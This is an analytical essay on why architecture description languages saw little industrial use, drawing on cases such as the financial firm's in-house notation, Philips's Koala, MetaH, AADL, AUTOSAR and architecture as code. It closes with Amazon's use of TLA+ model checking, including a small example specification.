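The financial firm in Woods and Bashroush's report had spent about 15 years building the system that ran its business. The system had about 20 major subsystems and over ten million lines of Java, C++, C# and Perl, all sharing a database of several terabytes. Some of the code had come from companies the firm acquired. Nobody understood the whole system, even in outline, and this was starting to make it harder to change. Senior managers wanted to modernise it and asked two experienced architects to document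 the existing system.

Since the managers hadn't decided what the description was for, the architects had to guess. They assumed that people would use it as a catalogue, to work out what a proposed change would affect, and to learn about parts of the system they didn't know. The development teams liked the idea but had "very little appetite" for doing the work. The architects concluded that the teams would tolerate almost no learning and almost no rework, and this ruled out most of the options:

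| Option | Why the architects rejected it |
|---|---|
| UML tailored to the system | The firm lacked the tools, and nearly all the teams lacked the background knowledge |
| Standard UML | Teams would resist it, and their models would diverge |
| ACME and xADL | Both could express the right kind of description, but needed a lot of tailoring and new tool support |
| Koala, AADL and other embedded-systems languages | Their analysis and code generation mattered little here, and they suited a different kind of software |
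| ArchiMate | It describes an enterprise, and the firm needed a description of software |
| Each team's own informal notation | The firm had already tried this, and the results were too varied to combine |

The architects already knew UML, so the issue was not that they found it difficult. They also considered whether programs should be able to process the description, but saw no compelling need and settled for restricted text formats that somebody could parse later.

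They "reluctantly" invented a small notation. It contained only the kinds of component found in this system, such as message-driven servers, overnight batch programs and data loaders, plus five kinds of connector and an "other" category. Teams drew the diagrams in Microsoft Visio, a general drawing tool, with a prepared set of shapes. A triangle stood for a user interface because it looks a little like a person's head and shoulders. The details went on wiki pages with fixed templates. The wiki provided one crude automatic check, since a misspelled component name usually produced a broken link.

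This ADL is informal. Its symbols got their meaning from the running system, where staff already knew how a message-driven server behaved. No program could have found a deadlock in the diagrams. But nearly every component was a file that the firm released and tracked, so anyone could check whether it existed. The architects believed that if they had asked for more abstract models, the project would have failed because of arguments that nobody could settle by looking at the system.

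The work took about six months. The architects spent roughly 60% of their time on it, about seven person-months in total, not counting the development teams' time. Some teams produced their descriptions with little help, but others were unable or unwilling, so the architects wrote most of their documentation. Sometimes the development manager saw no value in it. In other cases, people could not separate the structure of their subsystem from the details of its code and produced a confusing mixture of the two.

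Woods and Bashroush had hoped that such a simple, prescriptive notation would help people who found modelling hard, but it did not. They found no explanation in education, age, team size, location or type of subsystem. Even in the good teams, one or two people usually did all the modelling. This counts against the idea that a friendlier syntax would have led most engineers to use formal ADLs, although the evidence is informal observation at a single firm.

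The architects checked about 30% of the description against lists of the components in the production system. They found it highly complete but gave no error rate. Such a comparison can reveal a missing component, but not a wrong arrow or a server that expects its messages in a different order. The architects were also checking their own project.

The lists were a kind of architecture description, though a very minimal one. The firm used them for automated deployment, so someone had a practical reason to keep them complete, and the architects trusted them enough to check their own work against them.

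### A use nobody had planned

*Using an Architecture Description Language to Model a Large-Scale Information System*, an earlier conference version by Woods and Bashroush, ended with the architects moving on to other work. People agreed that the description was useful, but the project had "effectively ended". A reader could reasonably have assumed that the description, like many other documents, would never be revised.

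The later journal version adds that another group in the firm had adopted the description and was maintaining it, mainly to support the running of the system in production, a use nobody had foreseen at the outset. The architects had also demonstrated the description to senior technical managers and suggested uses such as incident post-mortems and regulatory enquiries. The managers' reactions ranged from fairly neutral to very positive, but the group that maintained the description did so for its own continuing work.

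The document fared differently once somebody's regular work depended on it. People who run a production system presumably need to know which server feeds which whenever something fails, and a wrong answer would slow them down. The notation does not explain the change, because it was the same before and after.

The evidence is weaker for what happened after the project than for the project itself. The architects had left by then, and Woods and Bashroush wrote only that the description appeared to have stayed in use and to have kept growing and evolving. They did not report how often the production group revised it or whether using it ever changed a decision. The group had also come across the description by chance, and otherwise the seven months of work would probably have been wasted.

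### Televisions built from their descriptions

Philips developers could not build a television's software without the Koala description. The company describes this in a book chapter written with Koala's designer, van Ommering, in *Philips Consumer Electronics Software for Televisions*. In 1996 the television department's software architects expected serious trouble from the growing number of product variants, so they asked the company's research division for help. The researchers designed Koala from parts of existing component models.

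A Koala component declares the interfaces it provides and the interfaces it requires. An interface here is a set of functions that one component can call in another. Somebody then connects them, roughly like this:

```
component Television {
  contains
    component Menu  menu;
    component Tuner tuner;
  connects
    menu.channels = tuner.channels;
}
```

The menu requires a way to change channels, and the tuner provides one. The Koala compiler uses the description to generate C code and header files that direct the menu's calls to the tuner's functions. It also generates the makefile, the instructions for compiling and linking the program, which programmers would otherwise write by hand. An architect can make a television with a different tuner by changing the configuration, without changing the menu's code.

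Koala has parameters and switches to handle variations inside a larger component. For example, a switch might select a European or an American tuner according to the region. If the region is known when Philips builds the software, the compiler can connect the menu directly to the right tuner. Otherwise, it generates code to make the choice at run time. The *Koala Tools* page, which documents a software package for the language, describes this as partial evaluation, meaning that the compiler works out in advance whatever doesn't depend on later information. This was valuable because televisions had little memory and processing power, and most of this flexibility added no overhead once the set was running.

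About 10% of the television code was in Koala and the rest was in C. That was enough to keep the structural description current, because programmers who changed how components were connected had to update the description to get a working build. The compiler could also enforce rules about which groups of components may use which others. Koala descriptions could therefore stop a release without anyone outside the company looking at them.

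This protection covers only structure. Koala's compiler, like Darwin's, would have accepted the rewritten server in the session example because the server's interfaces had not changed.

Koala took a long time to produce results. Philips's television department could not spare its key people to build a new architecture while it was still shipping products on the old one, so the research division did much of the work. The researchers spent 1998 setting up the architecture and 1999 building a first product with the department. That product failed for non-technical reasons. The second succeeded in 2000, and within two years all of Philips's mid-range and high-end televisions used the approach. The department had 250 developers, and several of its managers were willing to defend the project through three years without results.

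Van Ommering reports that product variants then disappeared from the architects' list of problems, and that software stopped delaying the release of new televisions. Earlier architectures had lasted less than five years, but this one had not needed replacing after six. But Philips had also reorganised its development teams around shared components, and the chapter attributes the success to the business, the process and the organisation as well as the technology, so it is unclear how much Koala would have achieved alone.

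Because Koala had worked, architects who joined in 2002 or later had never experienced the trouble with variants. Some saw Koala as an in-house tool that took effort to maintain, and some wanted to remove it altogether. This is slightly alarming for anyone who hopes that a specification will win permanent support by preventing problems, since the people who inherit it see the effort of maintaining it but not the problems it prevents.

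### A schedule the computer can keep

MetaH offered something Koala did not, which was a mathematical analysis of the system before anyone ran it. Honeywell designed the language for avionics, the electronic systems of aircraft. A guidance computer runs several tasks over and over, and each run has to finish before the next one is due. Consider three invented tasks on one processor:

| Task | Longest time per run | Runs every | Share of the processor |
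|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 4 ms | 10 ms | 40% |
| Navigation | 6 ms | 20 ms | 30% |
| Target tracking | 20 ms | 50 ms | 40% |

If task *j* needs at most *Cⱼ* milliseconds every *Tⱼ* milliseconds, the fractions *Cⱼ*/*Tⱼ* must add up to at most 1. Here they add up to 1.1, so in the worst case the processor has 110 milliseconds of work every 100 milliseconds, and some task will be late whatever order they run in. A test might not reveal this, because the tasks may rarely all take their longest time together.

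The engineers could run target tracking every 100 milliseconds if the missile can still hit its target that way. That would cut tracking's share of processor time to 20% and the total to 90%. MetaH's analyser used rate-monotonic analysis, which assumes that the tasks that run most often have priority. Under this rule, tasks can miss their deadlines even when the total is below 100%, so the analyser has to check the worst case. Here, steering and navigation keep interrupting target tracking, which at worst finishes 76 milliseconds after it was due to start. That is within its 100-millisecond limit, ignoring the short time it takes to switch between tasks.

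The MetaH tools then used the same description to generate the executive, the program that starts each task and passes data between tasks. The running system also enforced the time limits, so if a programmer made target tracking slower than the description allowed, the steering task would still get its 4 milliseconds. This connected the analysis to the product in a way that Wright did not.

A US Army laboratory tried MetaH on an existing missile guidance system, which it was moving to new hardware and a newer programming language. Lewis, Feiler and colleagues reported the results in *Improving Predictability in Real Time Avionics and Space Systems*, a 2001 conference paper. The system had 12 to 16 concurrent tasks. Engineers supplied 12,000 lines of application code, and the tools generated a 3,000-line executive, which ran on another 3,000 lines of standard MetaH services. The two processors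 had little spare capacity, so the team relied heavily on the scheduling analysis when dividing up its simulation of the missile's flight.

The engineers estimated that they had saved 40% of the total project effort compared with using the programming language Ada alone. The missile's main contractor put the saving at 66%. Nobody did the work both ways, so both figures depend on a guess about how much effort Ada alone would have taken. The results of later moving the software to other systems are more convincing. The team moved it to several more combinations of processor, compiler and operating system, and each time it ran correctly on the first attempt, with its timing intact. These moves took about a tenth of the expected time on average.

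The hardware kept changing, and the laboratory benefited from its working description each time because the tools could regenerate the timing-sensitive code for the new machine. Still, this was a pilot project, and Lewis and colleagues did not report that the Army put the re-engineered software into a missile in service.

### AADL in aerospace

A committee of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which also sets aerospace standards, based AADL on MetaH. Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and the US Department of Defense are among the members of SAVI, an industry programme that has tried to use this kind of modelling. AVSI's *The System Architecture Virtual Integration Program* states that SAVI aims to reduce development costs through "virtual integration", in which companies combine and analyse models of their parts before they build the aircraft.

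Aircraft makers can use an architecture description language to catch mismatches between suppliers' parts early. For example, one supplier's device might send altitude in feet to another supplier's device that expects metres. If both suppliers state their units in a shared model, a tool can find the mismatch there. Otherwise, engineers may not discover it until the hardware arrives, or later. Carnegie Mellon University's *Architecture-Centric Virtual Integration Practice with AADL* (2018) includes measurement units, along with timing and redundancy, in a diagram of how embedded systems go wrong.

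*ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative* estimates how much companies would save on rework by analysing AADL models to find errors in requirements earlier. For an aircraft with 27 million lines of code, it puts the saving at about $2.4 billion of the $9.2 billion software cost, or roughly a quarter. This forecast comes from SAVI, a programme that was promoting the method, and it depends on assumptions about how many errors the models would catch. Still, a saving of that size would justify a lot of training, which helps explain why aerospace companies would pay for an ADL when the financial firm would not even buy a drawing tool for everyone.

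A further reason for the US Army is that it must establish that its aircraft are fit to fly. According to slides from the Software Engineering Institute (2023), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon, the cost of this approval keeps rising because more software has led to more failures when engineers put systems together. In response, the Army created its own virtual integration process. A customer in that position can require models from its suppliers, whatever they think of the notation.

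### What public AADL files reveal

Most aerospace models are private, so outsiders can't easily see how much companies use AADL. For *Mining Architectural Models in the Wild*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub repositories in March 2025 and found 2,870 AADL files, after excluding copied repositories and duplicate files. Of these, 1,115 (39%) passed validation by OSATE, the language's standard open-source tool, and make up the published dataset.

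Most of the models are small, with fewer than 50 components and fewer than 50 connections. The averages are 29.4 components and 34.0 connections. The largest model, with 934 components and 1,188 connections, is big enough to describe a serious subsystem, but most of the others are closer in size to an exercise or a demonstration.

Some of the 61% of public AADL files that the validator rejected may be sound when a tool reads them together with related files. Tran and colleagues treated each file as a separate model, although AADL descriptions often extend over several files, and they acknowledged that this may overlook dependencies between files. Passing the validator shows that a file is correct AADL, but not that it matches any real system.

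Aviation accounts for 27.4% of the validated models, the largest share of any domain, while smart devices and smart buildings together account for 36.6%. AADL's best-documented industrial users are in aerospace, so many of the public files probably come from research and teaching. Tran and colleagues did not classify the files by who wrote them or count organisations, so a single laboratory could have contributed dozens of models.

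They also collected only the latest version of each file, so the dataset can't show whether anyone keeps the models current. They ran an automatic conformance check on three groups of models, and all the models passed. But the check compared the models with reference architectures (general templates for a type of system, such as a smart home), not with running code, where drift occurs.

The dataset is therefore good evidence that AADL still has working tools and at least a modest public following more than twenty years after MetaH's missile project, but it is poor evidence for or against industrial use. Tran and colleagues described AADL as one of the most widely used architectural languages in industry, but they relied on the survey by Malavolta and colleagues, which is more than a decade old.

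### Two descriptions of a car

Car manufacturers had two ways to describe their software, and they adopted AUTOSAR much more widely than the other. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that began in 2003, standardised how companies describe software components and assign them to the small computers in a car. Tools use these descriptions to generate the code that carries data between components. A carmaker can then buy software from one supplier and hardware from another with some confidence that they will work together.

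EAST-ADL lets engineers describe a car's features and functions before they have decided on software components, and it leaves the implementation to AUTOSAR. In their journal report, Woods and Bashroush listed EAST-ADL among the ADLs with industrial applications, but Woods's later survey found it only in research projects.

The difference fits what happened at Philips. If an engineer neglects the AUTOSAR description, the connection between components doesn't work, whereas an engineer who neglects the EAST-ADL description may not notice a problem for months. But the two languages also differ in other ways. AUTOSAR solved a commercial problem between companies, and its members included many of the largest customers in the industry. Suppliers that wanted their business had a strong reason to use AUTOSAR even if they disliked the format.

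### General notations

UML and ArchiMate spread even though most of their users didn't generate code from them. UML combined several competing diagram styles, and the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, adopted it in 1997. Its main benefit is that an engineer can sketch a design and expect a colleague at another company to recognise the symbols. This takes little effort, particularly when the sketch is temporary. But when the financial firm's architects needed consistent models from 20 teams, even UML required more tools and knowledge than the firm had.

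ArchiMate is for people who manage a company's whole collection of systems. An architect at an insurer might use it to show that the claims department depends on an application that runs on a server due for replacement. This gives managers and engineers an overview they can both discuss. The architects at the financial firm found ArchiMate's basic concepts a poor fit because they needed to describe the inside of one very large system.

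Public collections contain many models in both notations. Tran and colleagues listed one with more than 10,000 models in UML and Ecore, a related format, and another with 977 in ArchiMate, slightly fewer than in their own AADL collection. This difference doesn't show that AADL is more popular, because researchers gathered and filtered the collections in different ways, and companies have good reason not to publish models of their internal systems.

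SysML, a relative of UML for systems that combine hardware and software, has moved closer to the formal ADLs. Version 1 was an extension of UML, but version 2, which the Object Management Group adopted in 2025, has its own foundation with a meaning defined in formal logic. Engineers can also write models as text, which makes it easier to store them with code and compare versions. These changes answer several old complaints about UML. But the standards body's vote is evidence of agreement among toolmakers and large customers, and companies have not had the final standard long enough to show whether they will keep their models current.

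### Participants' accounts

Reports of success with an ADL usually come from people who helped develop the language or run the project. Koala's designer worked on the Philips chapter. The 2001 missile paper had authors from the Army command that ran the trial and from Honeywell, which developed MetaH. Its first author, Bruce Lewis, also appears in the Software Engineering Institute's 2023 slides, by then at a company working on the Army's virtual integration process. The financial report has two authors, one of whom led the project it describes.

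The participants who wrote these reports knew details that an outsider would miss, and they were often candid. Woods and Bashroush admitted that their notation failed to help weak modellers, and the Philips chapter mentions the architects who wanted to remove Koala. The greater problem is that when the same engineers do the work and estimate how long it would have taken without the method, they can easily overstate its benefit, even if they are honest. There is less room for this bias when the evidence is that televisions were on sale for years or that software runs correctly on each new processor.

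Participants also choose which projects to write up, and a team that abandons an ADL after four months has little reason to publish. The Philips chapter is a rare exception. In one short paragraph, van Ommering mentions that another part of the company tried a similar approach and failed. Its developers could in theory have built many products from their shared components, but they concentrated so much on making the components general that they never finished a product. The organisation then went back to building a single product, and succeeded.

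## Which of the reported reasons explain the low adoption

Teams that abandoned an ADL rarely wrote about it, so the usual explanations for low adoption need another test, such as comparing the languages. If a defect deterred companies, they should have adopted languages without it more often than languages with it. Too few ADLs reached industry to measure how much each defect mattered, but even a few cases can show that companies adopted a language despite a defect, or that removing the defect didn't lead to adoption.

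### Specialised languages were easier to use

Companies adopted AADL, Koala and MetaH even though all three are specialised for embedded systems. Woods and Bashroush came to see specialisation as an advantage. At the financial firm, people found a notation easier to use the more closely it matched their own system. Most of them didn't really understand "component" and "connector" until the architects offered specific types they already knew, such as a message-driven server. With a general-purpose language, every user has to translate the generic terms into types they know.

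Hilliard and Rice complained instead that ADLs covered too few aspects of a system. This explanation is better supported, because all three industrial languages covered more than components and their interactions. "Narrow scope" can therefore mean specialising in one kind of system, which probably helped adoption, or offering a single view, which may have hurt it.

### An ADL designed for extension

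Dashofy, van der Hoek and Taylor (2005), in *A comprehensive approach for the development of modular software architecture description languages*, tried to remove another of the reported defects. They argued that researchers had designed earlier notations without considering reuse or extension, so adapting one to a new purpose took about as much effort as inventing a new one. Their own language, xADL 2.0, consists of modules, each of which is an XML schema (a file of rules about which elements a document may contain).

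Suppose a manufacturer sells a television with optional parts. Its architects could keep the standard xADL module for components and add a small one for marking a component as optional. The general tools read the language's schemas and adapt to changes automatically, so an editor can offer the new marking without reprogramming. But somebody still has to write a tool that interprets the "optional" markings to work out which parts belong in a particular television.

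xADL had both an extension mechanism and tools, and Dashofy and his co-authors reported industrial applications to aircraft software and spacecraft systems. But ten years later Woods and Bashroush described it as "not used in mainstream practice", and it is not among the three languages that Woods found in industrial projects. An extension mechanism is most useful to people who want to build a language, and the financial firm that rejected xADL only wanted to describe its system.

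The firm did use extension in a much simpler form. Its notation borrowed the stereotype from UML, a type name that anyone can write on a symbol between double angle brackets. A team with an unusual component could invent a type for it in a few seconds, and the label had no formal meaning. Some practitioners therefore had a use for extension, but making a formal language extensible, as xADL did, was not enough to get practitioners to adopt it.

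### UML and the case for better tools

UML spread widely even though its diagrams were ambiguous, which designers of formal languages considered a serious defect. Rational Software, which employed UML's three principal designers, and other vendors sold modelling tools, so they had a stronger commercial reason than any university group to polish the tools, write manuals and train customers. UML's success is some of the best evidence for the view that poor tools and documentation held ADLs back. The main weakness of this evidence is that many people used UML for temporary sketches, so it doesn't show that good tools will make a team maintain a description.

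The financial firm provides a more direct comparison, because the same people used a wiki for text and Visio for diagrams on the same project. Everyone had access to the wiki and filled in the text without difficulty. Some people didn't have Visio and others didn't know how to use it, so the architects drew some of the diagrams themselves. Documentation also mattered, and Woods and Bashroush considered a fully worked example their most important support material, because people were much better at filling in gaps than at creating something from instructions.

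Tools and documentation clearly affected how easily a willing team could do the work. But the unwilling teams had the same wiki and worked example, so a difference in documentation does not explain why they were unwilling.

Researchers' own priorities also help explain why ADL tools were weak. *Does software architecture research have any impact on software architecture practice?* (Liu, Poort and colleagues, 2012) presented practitioners' views at a conference panel. One panellist, Woods, said that research values publication and formal soundness, while practice values delivery to customers and a low cost of adoption. Woods urged researchers to treat transferring their work to industry as a project in its own right. It would take patience, since even Spring, a popular Java framework, had needed more than five years. Immature tools may have kept companies away, but the tools may have been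 immature because of what universities reward.

### Technology, domain and business

In 2007 Medvidovic and Taylor returned to the subject with Dashofy, in *Moving Architectural Description from Under the Technology Lamppost*. (The title refers to the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.) By then UML had spread, and many of the ADLs they had compared in 2000 were obscure. Their explanation has roughly this structure:

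1. An architecture description should serve three sets of concerns. In the case of a television, a technical concern is whether two components can deadlock, a domain concern is how to describe tuners and menus, and a business concern is how cheaply the company can make 20 models from the same parts.
2. The designers of early ADLs concentrated almost entirely on technology.
3. Companies choose a notation for its help with all three. The argument needs this premise, since otherwise a technically excellent language could have succeeded on its technical merits alone.
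4. Languages that served all three did better.

They concluded that most early ADLs failed to spread because their designers had neglected the domain and the business.

Woods's later survey supports the second premise, since most of the languages offered only one view and over half were not specific to any domain. Koala also fits the argument well, because Philips wanted it for a specific business problem. AUTOSAR solved a commercial problem between companies, and it is a useful further case because most of its spread came after 2007.

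The fourth premise is less secure, because people already knew by 2007 which languages had spread. "Business" is also a broad category. Companies seldom pay for a language unless they expect some commercial benefit, so almost any adopted language will seem, in hindsight, to have served a business concern. UML fits the theory poorly, since it belongs to no domain and still spread further than any ADL. Its large supply of tools and trained staff could be counted as a business benefit, but then the business explanation would include the tooling explanation, and it would be hard to say what evidence would count against it.

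xADL is also awkward for the 2007 argument. Its designers showed that they could extend it to describe product lines, which are families of products built from shared parts, and this is close to the problem Koala solved. It also had aerospace applications, but it stayed mostly in research. This would count more against the argument if a business had needed xADL to describe its products. Dashofy and Taylor, two of the three people who made the argument, had designed xADL.

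Other explanations also resemble the research of the people who offer them. Haider, McGregor and Bashroush listed poor support for managing product variants, tracing requirements, reusing parts of a description and showing multiple views, among other problems. Bashroush had helped design ADLARS, a language for product lines. Ozkaya and Kloukinas blamed difficult notations and designs that could not be built while they were developing a language that avoided both. Agreement among designers that something was missing is weak evidence that companies rejected the languages for that reason, although a researcher may build a language because they have correctly identified the problem.

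A fair test of the 2007 theory would have people score each language on the three concerns without knowing which ones companies had adopted.

### How drift removes the reason to maintain a description

Medvidovic, Dashofy and Taylor also noted that a team could verify an architecture description without any guarantee that the finished system matched it. When the system drifts from its description, the damage is greater than one would expect from the number of errors.

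Suppose that each statement in a description has a 2% chance per month of becoming false without anyone noticing. After a year, about 22% of the statements would be false. If an engineer planning a change relies on five of them, the chance that all five are true is only about 30%. The engineer would be wise to read the code instead, in which case the description saves no work.

If a programmer checks one of those five statements and corrects it if necessary, the engineer's chance of having five true statements rises by about 8 percentage points, to 38%. If the other four had been reliable, the same work would have raised the chance from 78% to 100%, a gain of 22 points. Maintenance is worth less in a description that has already drifted, so people do less of it, and the description drifts further. These figures are invented and assume that errors are independent, but the pattern doesn't depend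 on the exact rate.

Bucaioni and colleagues cite an industrial case study in which flaws in the documentation caused more than 70% of the mismatches between the architecture description and the code. A programmer there who found a mismatch should usually have trusted the code. Programmers who find the description wrong a few times will probably stop consulting it.

Drift can explain why teams abandon descriptions, but it explains less well why so few tried a formal ADL in the first place. An experienced architect might decline because they expect drift, but most of the practitioners in Ozkaya's Turkish survey had never heard of an ADL. Disuse can also cause drift, because errors in a description go unnoticed when nobody uses it.

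### Descriptions that the build depends on

Poor integration into the software life cycle is the reported reason most closely tied to drift, and the comparison supports it more than the other four. Koala and MetaH both generated part of the product, so programmers who changed the structure had to update the description.

Engineers have since adopted another kind of description very widely. In "infrastructure as code", they write a text file listing the servers, databases and network connections a system needs, and a program creates them. Bucaioni and colleagues examined an Amazon product for managing fleets of connected vehicles. The documentation for one of its modules contains a diagram of the logical architecture, but nothing keeps the diagram consistent with the system. The module also has a template listing more than 30 components, and Amazon's cloud service builds the module from it.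 If an engineer leaves a database out of the template, the service doesn't create the database, whereas the diagram can stay wrong for years without causing this kind of problem.

Engineers learn strict, machine-readable notations when doing so saves them work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply dislike such notations. The protection is limited, though, because somebody can still change a running server by hand, and the template doesn't describe the logical design. In Amazon's example, even matching the logical components to the physical ones is not straightforward.

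Integration was not enough for adoption either. Darwin and UniCon also had compilers that worked from the description, but Woods found neither language in industrial use. Darwin's approach reached industry only through Koala, once a company had a problem that the approach solved. Making the build depend on a description is a good way to keep the description current after a company has adopted the language, but it is a poor predictor of adoption.

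### Who pays and who benefits

According to the incentive account, descriptions are never written or go out of date because some people do the work of writing them while others get most of the benefit. At the financial firm, the development teams already knew their own subsystems, so the description was useful mainly to people elsewhere, such as managers who wanted an overview and engineers who needed to understand another team's subsystem.

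Suppose each of the firm's 20 teams needs ten days a year to keep its part of the description current. That work saves the team two days and each of the other 19 teams one day. The firm saves 21 days for every ten spent, but the team that does the writing loses eight. If its manager is responsible only for that team's deadlines, the manager will put off updating the description.

This matches the reception the project got. Woods (2012), in *Using an ADL to describe a large information system*, recalled "little enthusiasm" among 20 teams at four main sites, and wrote that the architects had to sell the project "at every level and every stage". The teams liked the idea in general, but they may have wanted a description to exist without wanting to write it themselves.

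One good reply is that better tools would have changed the balance. If a tool had cut the work from ten days to one, each team would have gained a day overall and needed no persuading. The two accounts concern different sides of the same comparison. Better tools reduce the writer's work, while a build that depends on the description, or a customer who insists on it, raises the writer's benefit or the penalty for neglect.

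The incentive account still explains more of the evidence. It explains why the lists used for automated deployment at the financial firm were complete, why the production group maintained a description it had found by chance, and why suppliers put up with AUTOSAR. It also helps explain the weak tools, because neither researchers nor product teams had much to gain from finishing them. But the tooling account explains UML's spread more naturally, and it explains why the firm's teams could manage a wiki but not a drawing program.

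The incentive account could be stretched to fit any case, as "business concerns" can, because one can always say afterwards that whoever maintained a description must have had a reason. It needs a criterion we can apply in advance, such as whether the writer's own work stops or suffers when the description is wrong. Koala meets this criterion, unlike a diagram in a manual.

### What architecture as code leaves unsolved

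Practitioners have recently tried to apply the lesson of infrastructure as code to whole architectures. In "architecture as code", a team keeps its architecture description as machine-readable text in the program's version-control system, and tools generate diagrams and documents from it. Bucaioni and colleagues found only one peer-reviewed study of the approach, along with 33 blogs, videos, product pages and similar sources. These mentioned more than 40 tools, but only a few could analyse an architecture, and relatively few were integrated with development practices.

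Pontillo, Bucaioni and colleagues, in *Architecture as Code in Industry*, studied three clients of a European consultancy:

- A private bank wrote its diagrams in a text language but relied entirely on manual reviews to keep them accurate.
- A large banking group had a program that drew diagrams from spreadsheets its development teams filled in. Architects checked the content by hand.
- A financial and insurance group had connected its documents to the automated process that builds and releases its software. When a reviewer approved a change, the process generated a new PDF, raised the version number and published the result.

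Even in the most automated case, the steps that Pontillo and colleagues list mainly ensure that the published document matches its source text. People still had to judge whether the text was right, so the process could publish a new, well-formatted document that contradicted the code. Pontillo and colleagues use the term "silent drift" for what happens when a team keeps its documents as code but neither regenerates nor validates them.

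The study covered only three clients of one company and didn't measure errors or time saved, so it can't show how common any of this is. Its account of the banking group is also inconsistent, mentioning automated checks of the running system in one place and the absence of automated conformance checks in another. But these organisations had version control, familiar text formats and free diagram tools, far more than an ADL user had in 1995. Better tools had made the descriptions easier to write, but two of the three organisations still had no automatic way to keep them consistent with the code.

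Bucaioni and colleagues think that keeping a description consistent with a changing system is mainly a practical problem. A solution has to show a clear return on investment, require little training and leave the organisation's processes mostly undisturbed. They also found that the tools had no mature way to record the reasons for a decision and no ready-made way to tell whether a description was complete. Ways to align a description with business goals remained largely unexplored.

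The missing reasons can matter even when the code conforms perfectly to its description. Suppose that in the repaired session description the server opens a session before it accepts a request, and the code does the same. A programmer who later wants to save memory may reverse the order in both files. The conformance check will still pass because the files match, and neither file records that accepting the request first caused a deadlock. A deadlock checker would catch this mistake, but many design decisions have no such checker.

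AI coding tools could make adoption more or less likely. Somma, Bucaioni and Pelliccione warn that these tools change code frequently and so increase the risk of drift. But O'Reilly's *Architecture as Code to Teach Humans and Agents About Architecture* presents machine-readable architecture as a guide for AI agents as well as people. If a programmer's coding agent makes fewer mistakes when the description is accurate, the programmer has a personal reason to maintain it, which the teams at the financial firm lacked.

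### Evidence that would separate cause from symptom

Woods's grades can't show whether good tools or outside users came first. At Philips, demand came before the tools. A historian could work out the order for each language by recording when a usable tool appeared, when the first outside team started a project and when the tool next improved.

The same method would work for drift inside a company. A wiki can record when people edit and read a page, and an auditor could compare old versions of the description with old versions of the code. If errors accumulated while readership was steady and readers then left, drift probably caused people to stop using the description. If readers left before the errors accumulated, the description had some other problem.

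An experiment would be better still. A large company could randomly assign its teams to four groups. One would get a much better tool for updating descriptions, another would get budget credit for the time it spent on them, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. After a year, people from outside the teams would check a random sample of statements in the descriptions against the code and ask whether anyone had used the descriptions to make a decision. If the tooling account is right, the better tool should produce most of the improvement by itself. If the incentive account is right, teams with the credit should keep their descriptions current even with the old tool. The incentive should not be a build that fails on every mismatch, because such a build is also a better tool, and the result would fit both accounts.

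Pontillo and colleagues plan to track the use of architecture as code over time, measuring, for example, how long updates take and how often systems violate their descriptions. The timing is good because cheap AI agents could help show whether effort explains the low adoption. If an agent can update a description with almost no effort and teams still let it go out of date, the effort of writing it will be a much less plausible explanation.

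## Formal specification in commercial software development

An architecture description tries to cover a whole system, so it takes a lot of work to write and maintain. Engineers can instead specify only one difficult part, such as the algorithm that keeps copies of a customer's data consistent. The best-documented commercial example is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, where engineers have written formal specifications since 2011.

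### A small TLA+ specification

AWS began with TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport developed from logic and set theory. A TLA+ specification gives the variables that make up a system's state, its starting state, and the steps it can take between states.

Suppose a storage service is moving a record to a new server. The new copy can be in three states: it doesn't exist yet, it is in the server's memory, or it is on the server's disk. A restart wipes the memory but not the disk.

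```
VARIABLES original, copy

Init    == original = TRUE /\ copy = "none"

Send    == original /\ copy = "none" /\ copy' = "memory" /\ UNCHANGED original
Save    == copy = "memory" /\ copy' = "disk" /\ UNCHANGED original
Delete  == copy /= "none" /\ original' = FALSE /\ UNCHANGED copy
Restart == copy' = (IF copy = "disk" THEN "disk" ELSE "none") /\ UNCHANGED original

Next    == Send \/ Save \/ Delete \/ Restart
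Safe    == original \/ copy /= "none"
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `/=` means "is not equal to". A prime marks a variable's value after the step. `Delete` can happen whenever some copy exists, and it removes the original. `Next` allows any of the four steps. `Safe` means that the record still exists somewhere, and the engineers want it to be true in every state.

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, starts from `Init` and tries every possible step, then repeats this from each new state. It finds a state that breaks `Safe` and reports the steps that led there: `Send`, `Delete`, `Restart`. The service deleted the original while the new copy was only in memory, and then the new server restarted. An engineer can fix this by allowing `Delete` only when `copy = "disk"`. TLC then finds four reachable states, and the record exists in all of them.

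Real protocols often have too many states to check them all, so engineers usually check a version with only a few servers and messages. If they find no errors, that is strong evidence that larger versions are correct, but not a proof.

Wright's users could search for deadlocks in much the same way, but they had to describe components and connectors first. With TLA+, an engineer can specify only the algorithm that is causing trouble.

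### Bugs in Amazon's designs

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 Amazon engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and that seven teams were using it. It gives details of six specifications, which covered the storage services S3 and EBS, the database DynamoDB, and a lock manager that coordinates programs sharing data.

| Part of the system | Lines | Result |
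|---|---|---|
| S3, network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB, replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS, volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | More confidence, but missed a bug of a kind nobody had checked for |
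| Lock manager, replication | 318 | One bug, and support for an aggressive optimisation |

Tim Rath, who created DynamoDB's replication mechanism, tested it extensively and wrote informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification of the mechanism in a couple of weeks. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the problem.

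Newcombe and colleagues were sure that other methods would not have found some of these bugs. That is hard to verify, but one of their cases comes close to testing it. Bogdan Munteanu specified an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed did not work. Munteanu had the advantage of knowing there was a bug to look for, but the flaw in the fix was previously unknown.

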